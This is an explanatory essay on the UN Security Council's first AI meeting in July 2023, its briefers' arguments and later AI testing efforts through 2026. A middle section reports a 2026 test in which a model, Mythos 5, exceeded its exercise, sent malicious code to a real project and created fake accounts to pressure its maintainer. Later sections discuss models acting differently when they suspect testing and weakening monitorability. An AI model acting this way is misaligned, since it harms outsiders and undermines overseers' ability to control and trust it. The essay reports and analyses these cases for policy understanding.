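# The first UN Security Council meeting on artificial intelligence, 18 July 2023

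## How the meeting came about, who chaired it and who spoke

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom convened it in New York under the title "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security", and the British Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Three people briefed the Council: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All fifteen Council members also spoke. The Council adopted no text, and no member had proposed one.

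OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than eight months before the 18 July meeting. The chatbot had made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) familiar to people who had never followed the field, including diplomats. Four speakers mentioned ChatGPT by name.

### The Council and its kinds of meeting

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. It matters which body takes up a subject because the Council can pass resolutions that bind all UN members, while most of what the Assembly passes is a recommendation.

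The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month. The president chairs the meetings, draws up the month's programme with the other members and by custom adds one or two meetings on subjects it chooses, known as signature events, and picks the outside speakers for them. The president gets no extra vote. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and a statement on behalf of the whole Council needs the consent of all fifteen members. A president can therefore put a subject before the other members fairly easily but cannot make them act on it.

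Britain chose to hold a briefing, a formal meeting at which invited speakers report and Council members respond, so 178 of the UN's 193 members had no chance to speak. States outside the Council may speak in an open debate, another formal format, which the Council used when it returned to AI in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, that session was meant as a platform for member states to exchange views.

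An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering of Council members outside the formal agenda. It cannot produce a decision and may leave little record. PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) reports that Britain and the United States blocked the UN webcast of one such meeting, which Russia organised in April 2023. The UN archives have no recording of that meeting. The 18 July meeting was formal, so it has an official verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

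### In what sense it was the first

Cleverly told the Council that this was its first-ever discussion of AI, which slightly overstated its novelty. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, listed three earlier meetings on related subjects in its July forecast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023): a virtual debate on cybersecurity on 29 June 2021, a meeting on technology and peacekeeping on 18 August 2021, and a briefing on technology and security on 23 May 2022. Speakers had raised AI in some of them. Ecuador's ambassador also recalled a Council resolution of March 2020 that supported wider use of new technology in peacekeeping.

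China also claimed to have been first. In May 2021, during its presidency of the Council, it organised an Arria-formula meeting with Kenya and Mexico on the impact of emerging technologies on peace and security. On 18 July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, reminded the Council of that meeting and said it had brought technologies such as AI to the Council's attention "for the first time". This is compatible with Britain's claim, because the 2021 meeting was informal and covered emerging technologies in general. The July 2023 meeting was the first formal one about AI alone, which is how Security Council Report described it.

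### Why Britain put AI on the programme

By July 2023 the British government was already campaigning on AI. On 29 March it had published a white paper on regulation with five principles. AI systems should be safe and secure, companies should be open about how they work, the systems should treat people fairly, someone should answer for what they do, and people should be able to challenge a decision and have it put right. The government wanted to apply existing rules, sector by sector. On 7 June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. Britain then held the rotating presidency of the Security Council in July.

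James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, explained the choice to PassBlue on 27 June, saying Britain wanted to spend its month on the greatest threats to peace "of today and tomorrow". The threat of today was Russia's war in Ukraine, the subject of a ministerial meeting on 17 July. The AI briefing followed the next day. Kariuki hoped for "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how international cooperation could promote its safe use. He did not ask for a decision, and Security Council Report forecast that the meeting would have no outcome.

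Before a meeting, the Council's presidency usually sends the other members a concept note setting out the subject and questions. Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the UN, supplied the note for this meeting in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). Its distribution date is 17 July, which would have given delegations only one day with the official version.

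The note's section on opportunities is more concrete. Woodward listed conflict analysis and early warning, real-time ceasefire monitoring, more accurate mine clearance, and tools that let a mediator consult many people at once in their own dialects. The UN refugee agency was already using one example, Project Jetson, to forecast where people would have to flee. Woodward also suggested using AI to check compliance with sanctions and detect the spread of dangerous weapons, and mentioned common hopes for its use in medicine, education and climate adaptation.

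Woodward was briefer and more general about the risks. She wrote that "many leading experts", whom she did not name, had warned that more general AI systems, not yet developed, might endanger humanity. The nearer risks she listed were the misuse of AI in biology, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. She added that military use would change the nature of armed conflict, bringing both dangers and opportunities for peaceful resolution, and that attackers might hijack poorly secured AI systems. Her only figure on the risks came from a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers reported that false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. The survey is good evidence that disinformation harms peacekeeping, but weak evidence about generative AI, which had barely reached the public in 2022. The Russian representative later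 attacked the note for lacking concrete arguments, and that criticism has some basis in this part of it.

Woodward then put three questions to the members:

1. How can they promote the safe and responsible development of AI, for the sake of peace and security, while seizing its benefits for sustainable development?
2. How can AI improve the UN's tools for peace and security, and what precautions might its effects on peace operations require?
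3. How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

None of these required a decision from the Council. The closest thing to a task in the note was a suggestion that members take AI into account when they write mandates and resolutions.

### The choice of briefers

Security Council Report's forecast, dated 2 July, had Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, appearing beside Guterres instead of Clark and Zeng. PassBlue reported that Britain had still not announced any speakers on 3 July. Woodward's letter of 14 July named Clark and Zeng, and Security Council Report listed them in its preview of 17 July. Neither document gives a reason for the change. Both line-ups paired a leading figure from a Western AI company with a prominent name in Chinese AI,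 though Zeng was a scientist from a state academy and Lee was an investor.

Guterres had been Secretary-General since 2017. He still holds the post in December 2026, but his term ends on the 31st and the Council has not yet agreed on a successor. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported, based on leaked results, that two permanent members opposed the front-runner on 30 November.

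Clark had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, so he addressed the Council as an executive of a company that any regulation would affect. He was still at Anthropic in September 2026, as its head of public benefit, when Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

Zeng, whom the UN lists as Yi Zeng with his family name last, was then a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation and directed its laboratory for brain-inspired cognitive intelligence. He also co-directed a China-UK research centre on AI ethics and governance. In July 2026, a Chinese-language news report, 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), introduced him as a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

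Cleverly, the fourth main participant, was Foreign Secretary in Sunak's Conservative government. He later served as Home Secretary, and PoliticsHome's *Conservatives Select James Cleverly As 2028 London Mayoral Candidate* (2026) reported that his party chose him on 19 November 2026 as its candidate for Mayor of London in 2028.

### The morning of 18 July

The meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m. at UN headquarters in New York, although IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting* and Arab News' *UN Security council warns of ‘very serious consequences for global peace’* (2023) place it in London. Cleverly invited Clark and Zeng under rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure, which lets the Council hear people who do not represent a state. Both spoke by video, as an Associated Press story, ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech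 can't be trusted* (2023), reported, and a picture from UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows Zeng on the chamber's screens.

Guterres spoke first, followed by Clark, Zeng and then Cleverly for Britain. Ministers from Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates spoke next, and then diplomats from the other eleven members. Cleverly handed the chair to Woodward during the meeting. The official record lists both as president and doesn't give the time of the change, but the Emirati minister thanked "Mr. President" and the Albanian ambassador, the second-to-last speaker, addressed "Madam President", which suggests that the change happened between their speeches.

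Cleverly both presided over the meeting that morning and spoke for the United Kingdom. As president, he called and thanked the speakers and took no position on AI. Before giving his own views, he announced that he would speak "as the representative of the United Kingdom", and afterwards he said that he was resuming his functions as president. The UN press release on the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, keeps this distinction. The Associated Press and IET both introduced his remarks by noting that he chaired the meeting, so their readers could easily mistake a British position for the Council's.

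### What Cleverly said for Britain

He began with the benefits of AI, saying that the largest changes were still to come and that the gains would "surely be immense". They included medical discoveries, higher productivity, help with climate change, corruption and education, and perhaps less violent conflict.

Cleverly then said the subject belonged in the Council because AI would affect its work. AI could strengthen or upset global strategic stability, the condition in which no major power sees an advantage in striking first. It challenged basic assumptions about defence and deterrence, and it raised the moral question of who answers for lethal decisions on the battlefield. He was describing what might happen, and did not explain how it would come about. He was firmer on disinformation, saying there could "already be no doubt" that AI was changing its speed, scale and spread, with very harmful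 results for democracy and stability. He also warned that AI could help states and other groups in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction", but said it could also help stop such weapons from spreading.

Because AI "knows no borders", he argued, countries urgently needed to shape its governance together. Cleverly, in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, the text that his government published the same day, rested the British approach on four principles:

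- Open: AI should support freedom and democracy.
- Responsible: it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights.
- Secure: it should be safe and predictable by design, and should safeguard property rights, privacy and national security.
- Resilient: the public should be able to trust it, and critical systems must have protection.

This list differs from the white paper's five principles. Those five were for regulators dealing with companies, and two of them, transparency and a person's right to contest a decision, have no clear counterpart here. The new list adds freedom, democracy and national security. It suits an audience of governments but is harder to apply. Almost any state could claim to follow most of it, and a regulator could not test a product against "supports freedom".

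Cleverly looked mostly outside the Council for the practical work. He named UNESCO, the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, the OECD, the G20, the G7's Hiroshima process on generative AI and the Council of Europe, and said that AI companies would have to cooperate too. His one firm commitment was the summit that autumn, at which Britain would bring world leaders together to consider the risks of AI and decide how "coordinated action" could reduce them. He did not propose a resolution, a treaty or a new UN body, or repeat the concept note's suggestion about mandates. Britain seems to have wanted the Council to pay attention to AI, but to have preferred to negotiate at a meeting where it chose who was invited.

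That meeting took place at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to identify shared AI safety risks and develop policies to address them. The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the second day.

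## What Guterres, Clark and Zeng said the dangers were

The three briefers tried harder than Cleverly to explain why AI was dangerous, and their explanations were quite different.

### Guterres: four kinds of danger

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, began by noting that printed books took more than fifty years to spread across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT spread over an internet that already connected billions of people, and a product can spread fast without being dangerous. But speed matters to the rest of his argument, because governments usually need years to negotiate rules.

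He then described four kinds of danger, which he didn't separate as sharply as this:

- Malicious use: terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction". AI-enabled cyberattacks, he said, were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He also expected generative AI to spread disinformation and hate speech on a vast scale.
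- Malfunction: an AI system may fail to do what its makers intended. Guterres called this a huge area of concern, but gave it one sentence and no example.
- Unforeseen effects: a system may work as intended and still do harm. His example was social media, which companies built to connect people and which others now use to undermine elections and incite violence. (The example is partly one of malicious use, since those people mean to do it.)
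- Combination with other technologies: he found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming". He did not say what might happen, though his plea that humans never give up control of nuclear weapons suggests that he feared a machine with a part in the decision to launch.

Malicious use is the best developed of the four, although Guterres named no actual attack. Later tests support his claim that the technical barriers are low. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. A simulation measures what a model can do, but not how often criminals use it.

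Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could move around the world and leave very little trace. Private companies also led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He delivered this passage in French, in which he said only that *some* powerful models were already widely available.

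The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows that the first two reasons have held up well. UK AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Once thousands of people hold copies of a model, no government can recall it. The point about traces applies less well to making a model than to moving one, because training the most capable systems requires large computing facilities, which are hard to hide.

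Guterres said that the creators of generative AI had warned of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, but he offered no argument of his own for it. He said that doing nothing would be a failure of responsibility to present and future generations. Earlier in 2023, in remarks that *UN Secretary General recognises existential threat from AI* quotes, he had likewise said that the warnings were "loudest from the developers who designed it". The best-known warning of this kind is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

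Critics have replied to such warnings that company leaders gain from making their products sound powerful. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who signed the statement, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject before he had a company to promote. A more awkward problem is that Guterres himself had said a few minutes earlier that the designers of generative AI had "no idea" where it might lead. If so, their warnings are evidence of deep uncertainty more than of a known danger. That may still be enough for his purpose of persuading governments to prepare.

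### Clark: misuse and unpredictability

Clark began with his conclusion that the world could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". The Associated Press story on ClickOrlando turned this into a claim that big tech companies "can't be trusted" to guarantee safety, but those words are not in the UN Security Council record. Clark was discussing who should take part in developing AI and who should hold the developers to account, and his point would apply to well-meaning companies too.

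Clark began with the previous decade, when the English company DeepMind taught an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong. By 2023 developers were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilize the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. Clark expected the trend to continue, and he expected companies to keep directing it because they had the computers, the data and the money. He then named two dangers in AI systems themselves, their potential for misuse and their unpredictability, and one in the industry, the fragility that came from having so few developers.

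Clark's example of misuse came from biology. A system that helps people understand the science may also help them make biological weapons. Developers can partly separate the danger from the benefit. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Almost three years after the meeting, Clark still placed the full danger slightly in the future. In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, Clark (2026) predicted that by that November AI would be good enough at biology to matter greatly both to science and to the potential spread of bioweapons.

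Clark compared developing unpredictable AI systems to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". He said users would discover abilities that the developers had not anticipated, some of them harmful, and that a system might show subtle faults after its release that nobody had noticed while building it. The comparison doesn't prove that AI is unsafe, since engineers built useful steam engines before physicists had worked out the theory of heat, although many of the boilers exploded.

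### A test that went wrong in July 2026

A later case involving Clark's company, Anthropic, can be used to check this claim. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world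 harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute learned of the problem only when its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the model's actions. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access, and separately asked it what it thought of the attack.

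After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Other models behaved this way too, but Mythos 5 was the worst. In a second experiment with 100 invented scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Two of the eight models never did.

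This supports Clark fairly well. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the model's answers to direct questions were a poor guide to how it behaved. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured finishing the task above all, but they call their evidence "relatively indirect", which is close to what Clark meant about combustion. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, so the surprise was how serious it had become. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four other cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, one of them in January 2026 and undiscovered until August.

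The evidence has limits. All of it comes from hacking exercises, which reward attacks. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this awareness explained the improvement. The case also fits badly into Guterres's categories. The model competently pursued the goal it had been set, by means that nobody had approved. No malicious person was involved, and the model had not broken down in any ordinary sense.

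### AI as labour, and the power of those who sell it

Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a specific technology. People can buy and sell this labour at the speed of a computer, and it keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He argued that anyone who can sell a substitute for human labour to the whole world will gain influence, and that companies would acquire "immense political leverage" because only they were making one.

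Selling a useful product makes a company rich, but it gives the company political power only if the buyers come to depend on it, a step Clark left unstated. This could plausibly happen with labour, because a government or an army that has replaced much of its staff with one company's systems can't easily do without them. The company could then raise its price, choose its customers or withdraw the service. Buyers depend much less on any one company if many firms sell equally good systems or give them away. A gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models suggests that the leaders' advantage is short, at least in cyber work, although a few months may matter a lot when the technology is moving this fast.

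Clark said that a narrow class of companies controlled the new labour, and then that anyone with enough money and data could easily create an "artificial expert". Both statements can be true if a few firms build the general systems and many customers adapt them. But the power of the builders and the conduct of the customers are then separate problems, and a rule that reduces one may worsen the other. Giving more people access to the systems, for example, would weaken the companies but make misuse easier.

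By 2026 the analogy had become more literal. Clark told his Oxford audience that Anthropic felt like a company of 40,000 people rather than 4,000 because its staff delegated so much work to AI. He also said that a single researcher had run a team of nine AI agents in one experiment. Clark has a commercial interest in these claims, since they describe his own company's product.

In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, his published text of the speech, Clark explained why power mattered so much to him. He wrote that many people in the field put safety ahead of the concentration of power, but he thought the two were linked. Even if someone fully solved safety, unsolved concentration would make society so unstable that the success "may not mean much". He admitted that some people found this controversial. Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone will reply that people can later correct a bad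 distribution of power but not extinction. Clark's argument is more persuasive if the likely failures of safety are serious but survivable, or if a struggle for power would lead developers to neglect safety.

Clark listed Anthropic's Claude among the systems that "corporate interests" were developing, so he did not hide that his own company was one of the firms he was warning about. ClickOrlando reported a common suspicion about such warnings, which is that regulation helps rich companies that moved first because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Clark himself warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who are supposed to control it, and thought it would happen if governments could not test AI systems for themselves. But compulsory tests also cost money, and a company like Anthropic can afford them more easily than a small one. This objection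 doesn't refute his argument about power, but it is a reason to examine any particular rule that a leading company supports.

### Clark's silence on extinction

Neither the official record of Clark's speech nor his own text mentions extinction, existential risk or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). Within days, campaigners for a pause in AI development complained about this, some of them directly to Clark on Twitter. They thought the risk of extinction should have dominated the meeting. The omission was more noticeable because Guterres had just based his case for existential risk on the warnings of AI's creators, and Clark, the only AI developer to address the Council, spoke next without repeating them.

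In his preface, Clark names the "inherent safety challenges" of AI as one of two central issues, so he was not dismissing safety. He does not explain there why he left out the worst case. He may have judged that diplomats would respond better to warnings about biological weapons and corporate power, or thought the worst case too uncertain to put before them.

At Oxford in May 2026, Clark said that one could construct plausible scenarios in which AI killed every person on the planet, and that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think the technology free of risk. He said a slower pace would probably be good if countries could coordinate it, but commercial and geopolitical rivalry was drawing attention away from the danger to the species. NDTV (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that he also spoke of a "non-zero chance of killing everyone" and said that this risk "hasn't gone away". Neither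 phrase appears in his published text, which he had lightly edited. He gave no probability in either version, and "non-zero" could mean almost any probability. Others at his company, Anthropic, have since spoken publicly about the danger too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who wrote in September: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

### Zeng: no understanding, so no authority

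Zeng was the only briefer to say in his own voice that AI could cause human extinction. He opened by calling AI a powerful technology for sustainable development. Shortly before the extinction warning, he said that current systems, including generative AI, were "information-processing tools that seem intelligent" but had no real understanding, and so were not truly intelligent. For that reason, he said, people could not trust them as responsible agents in decision-making, and AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions about humans. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think" or "I suggest", since there is no "I" in the model, and said that AI should never pretend to be human.

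He added that AI should not automate diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries, because it might exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. A system could do that whether or not it understood anything.

Zeng argued that AI is not a responsible agent because it has no understanding. If "responsible" means reliable, that conclusion doesn't follow, since passengers trust autopilots that understand nothing. His conclusion is much stronger if the word means answerable, so that someone can demand reasons and assign blame. Nobody can punish a model for a wrongful killing, and that would be an objection to letting machines decide who dies even if they fully understood what they were doing.

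Zeng's premise that AI has no understanding is no longer credible, at least in mathematics, if understanding means following reasons and applying them to problems that nobody has solved before. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and co-authored new proofs the same year, as Clark told his audience at Oxford, and they now prove major theorems. Zeng may instead have meant that a model has no self, no experience and no stake in what its words refer to. His remark that AI would not know what people mean by "humans, death and life" suggests this reading. Proving theorems does not settle whether the premise is true in that sense. But in that sense it has little bearing on how well a machine will decide, so Zeng has to rely on the argument from answerability.

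In the July 2026 test, Mythos 5 could correctly answer, when asked directly, that its attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Whatever the model understood, the right answer did not determine what it did. Zeng's advice not to trust such systems with grave decisions therefore looks sounder than his reason for it.

### Zeng's two routes to extinction

Zeng told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said the near-term risk arose because people had found no way to protect themselves against AI that exploits human weaknesses. He didn't describe how this would lead to extinction, but his other warnings suggest one path, in which automated negotiation or disinformation deepens distrust between nuclear powers, or an overloaded officer accepts a machine's mistaken advice. The lack of a defence shows that a disaster is possible but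 doesn't show how likely it is, and a nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone.

The long-term route was superintelligence. Zeng said that humans had not given such a system any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. A being with no reason to protect people does not necessarily have a reason to harm them, so the argument needs a further premise, for instance that a superintelligence would want land, energy or materials that people need. Humans have wiped out many species in this way without hating them. Zeng may have had this in mind when he said that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment, but he did not explain the connection.

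Zeng's description of current AI as "not truly intelligent" does not contradict the claim that AI could cause extinction. A virus can kill millions without understanding anything, and a social media feed can exploit its users' anger without understanding what anger is. In the near-term route to extinction, the lack of understanding is part of the danger, because the system does not understand what it is destroying. The long-term route involves a future kind of AI, which Zeng's description was not meant to cover.

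Two accounts of the meeting each left out part of Zeng's argument. ClickOrlando quoted his view that AI was not truly intelligent but didn't mention extinction. Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, reported a warning about extinction from superintelligence but left out Zeng's claim that nearer and simpler systems also carried that risk.

### Where the three agreed and differed

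All three accepted that AI would bring large benefits, that people would misuse it, and that it could cause serious unintended harm. Guterres and Zeng both insisted on human control of weapons, especially nuclear weapons. Clark did not discuss this.

The three differed most on companies and extinction. Guterres treated the leading role of private firms as one of several things that made AI hard to govern. Clark, the developer among them, saw it as a danger in itself, and Zeng did not mention companies. Zeng said AI posed a risk of human extinction, Guterres relayed others' warnings of it, and Clark did not mention it until later.

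## What the briefers asked governments to do, and what followed

Clark had told the Council that developers did not understand their own systems, so he asked governments to learn how to test them. Guterres asked for more, including a new UN body and a treaty on autonomous weapons. Zeng suggested a Security Council working group. Both he and Guterres wanted humans to keep control of nuclear weapons. Governments were already discussing most of these ideas before July 2023, so later progress on them is poor evidence that the meeting had any influence.

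### Testing before rules

Clark, comparing AI with human labour, argued that it should go through tests and trial periods before anyone relies on it, as soldiers and emergency workers do. His practical argument was better. He listed several government plans that depended on somebody being able to test AI systems: the European Union's AI framework, China's new rules on generative AI, a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Britain's coming summit. Yet there were "no standards or even best practices" for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. A government that can't test a system has to take the developer's word for what it does, which makes it hard to hold the developer to account.

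Clark concluded that any sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate AI systems, and that any failed approach would start with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by measurements. In his published text, he calls testing "the most useful thing" to work on, but the UN Security Council record has "a useful thing".

His claim about standards was slightly too strong. Researchers had published tests for bias for years, and a few outside groups had begun to test models for dangerous abilities. But no government or industry body had decided which tests a developer should run, or what result should stop a release.

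The main objection to putting measurement first is that it may delay rules that don't depend on it. A government can require companies to report accidents, protect their models from theft and pay for the harm they cause without knowing exactly what a model can do. Clark's contrast between measured regulation and grand ideas leaves out such rules, and a company benefits if governments spend years perfecting their tests. He is more persuasive about rules that depend on a model's abilities. Nobody could enforce a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons without a way to tell which models do.

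### The government institutes

Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, three months before Clark spoke, with an initial budget of £100 million. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. The United States founded its own institute within NIST the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes. The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, a name that closely matches what Clark wanted. By then, Britain's institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

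It did so with the companies' permission. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

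The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department also gave it the job of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Clark had wanted governments to be able to test AI so that they could hold companies accountable, but a government can also use that ability to help its companies sell abroad.

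### Outsiders inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two of the leading companies went further and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would do similar work at OpenAI.

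They were let in because outsiders had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and much of the risk depends on how well its staff watch the model and respond to warnings. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument about timing is sound.

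The access has turned out narrower than "employee-like" suggests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. It has the right to publicly disclose the limits on its work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, much as Clark had said of testing in general more than three years earlier.

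METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. This improves on a company's unsupported word, because a nonprofit has less reason to play down the danger. However, it only partly removes the "information advantage" that Clark had complained of, since governments and the public still can't check the reasoning themselves.

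### Why the tests are getting harder

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but in March 2026 METR's Ajeya Cotra gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test could not measure the model's ability precisely because it had few very long tasks, many of the human times for those were guesses, and the model could already do nearly everything else in it.

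The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also of METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Writing longer tasks helps for a while, but someone has to find out how long each one takes a skilled person, which becomes slow and expensive when a task takes several days.

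A second problem is that models often suspect they are being tested, and one that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching may behave differently in ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape what it did. Anthropic found this in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. According to cheema, the 43 per cent figure is hard to use because Anthropic did not say how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

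UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Some were weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). This matters because monitoring is the obvious fallback when pre-release tests can't be trusted.

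The institute's own hacking exercise in July 2026 showed that testing can itself do harm, and the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and could resume most of its work.

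### A new UN body, and three models for it

Guterres did not quite propose a new UN body himself. He welcomed "calls from some Member States" for one, and named three organisations that might inspire it. They do very different things:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. Its staff visit nuclear sites and check that states have not diverted material to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards. Governments agree on common rules for air travel through it, and then apply those rules to their own airlines and airports.
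- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses science. It reviews published research and reports what scientists know, without telling governments what to do.

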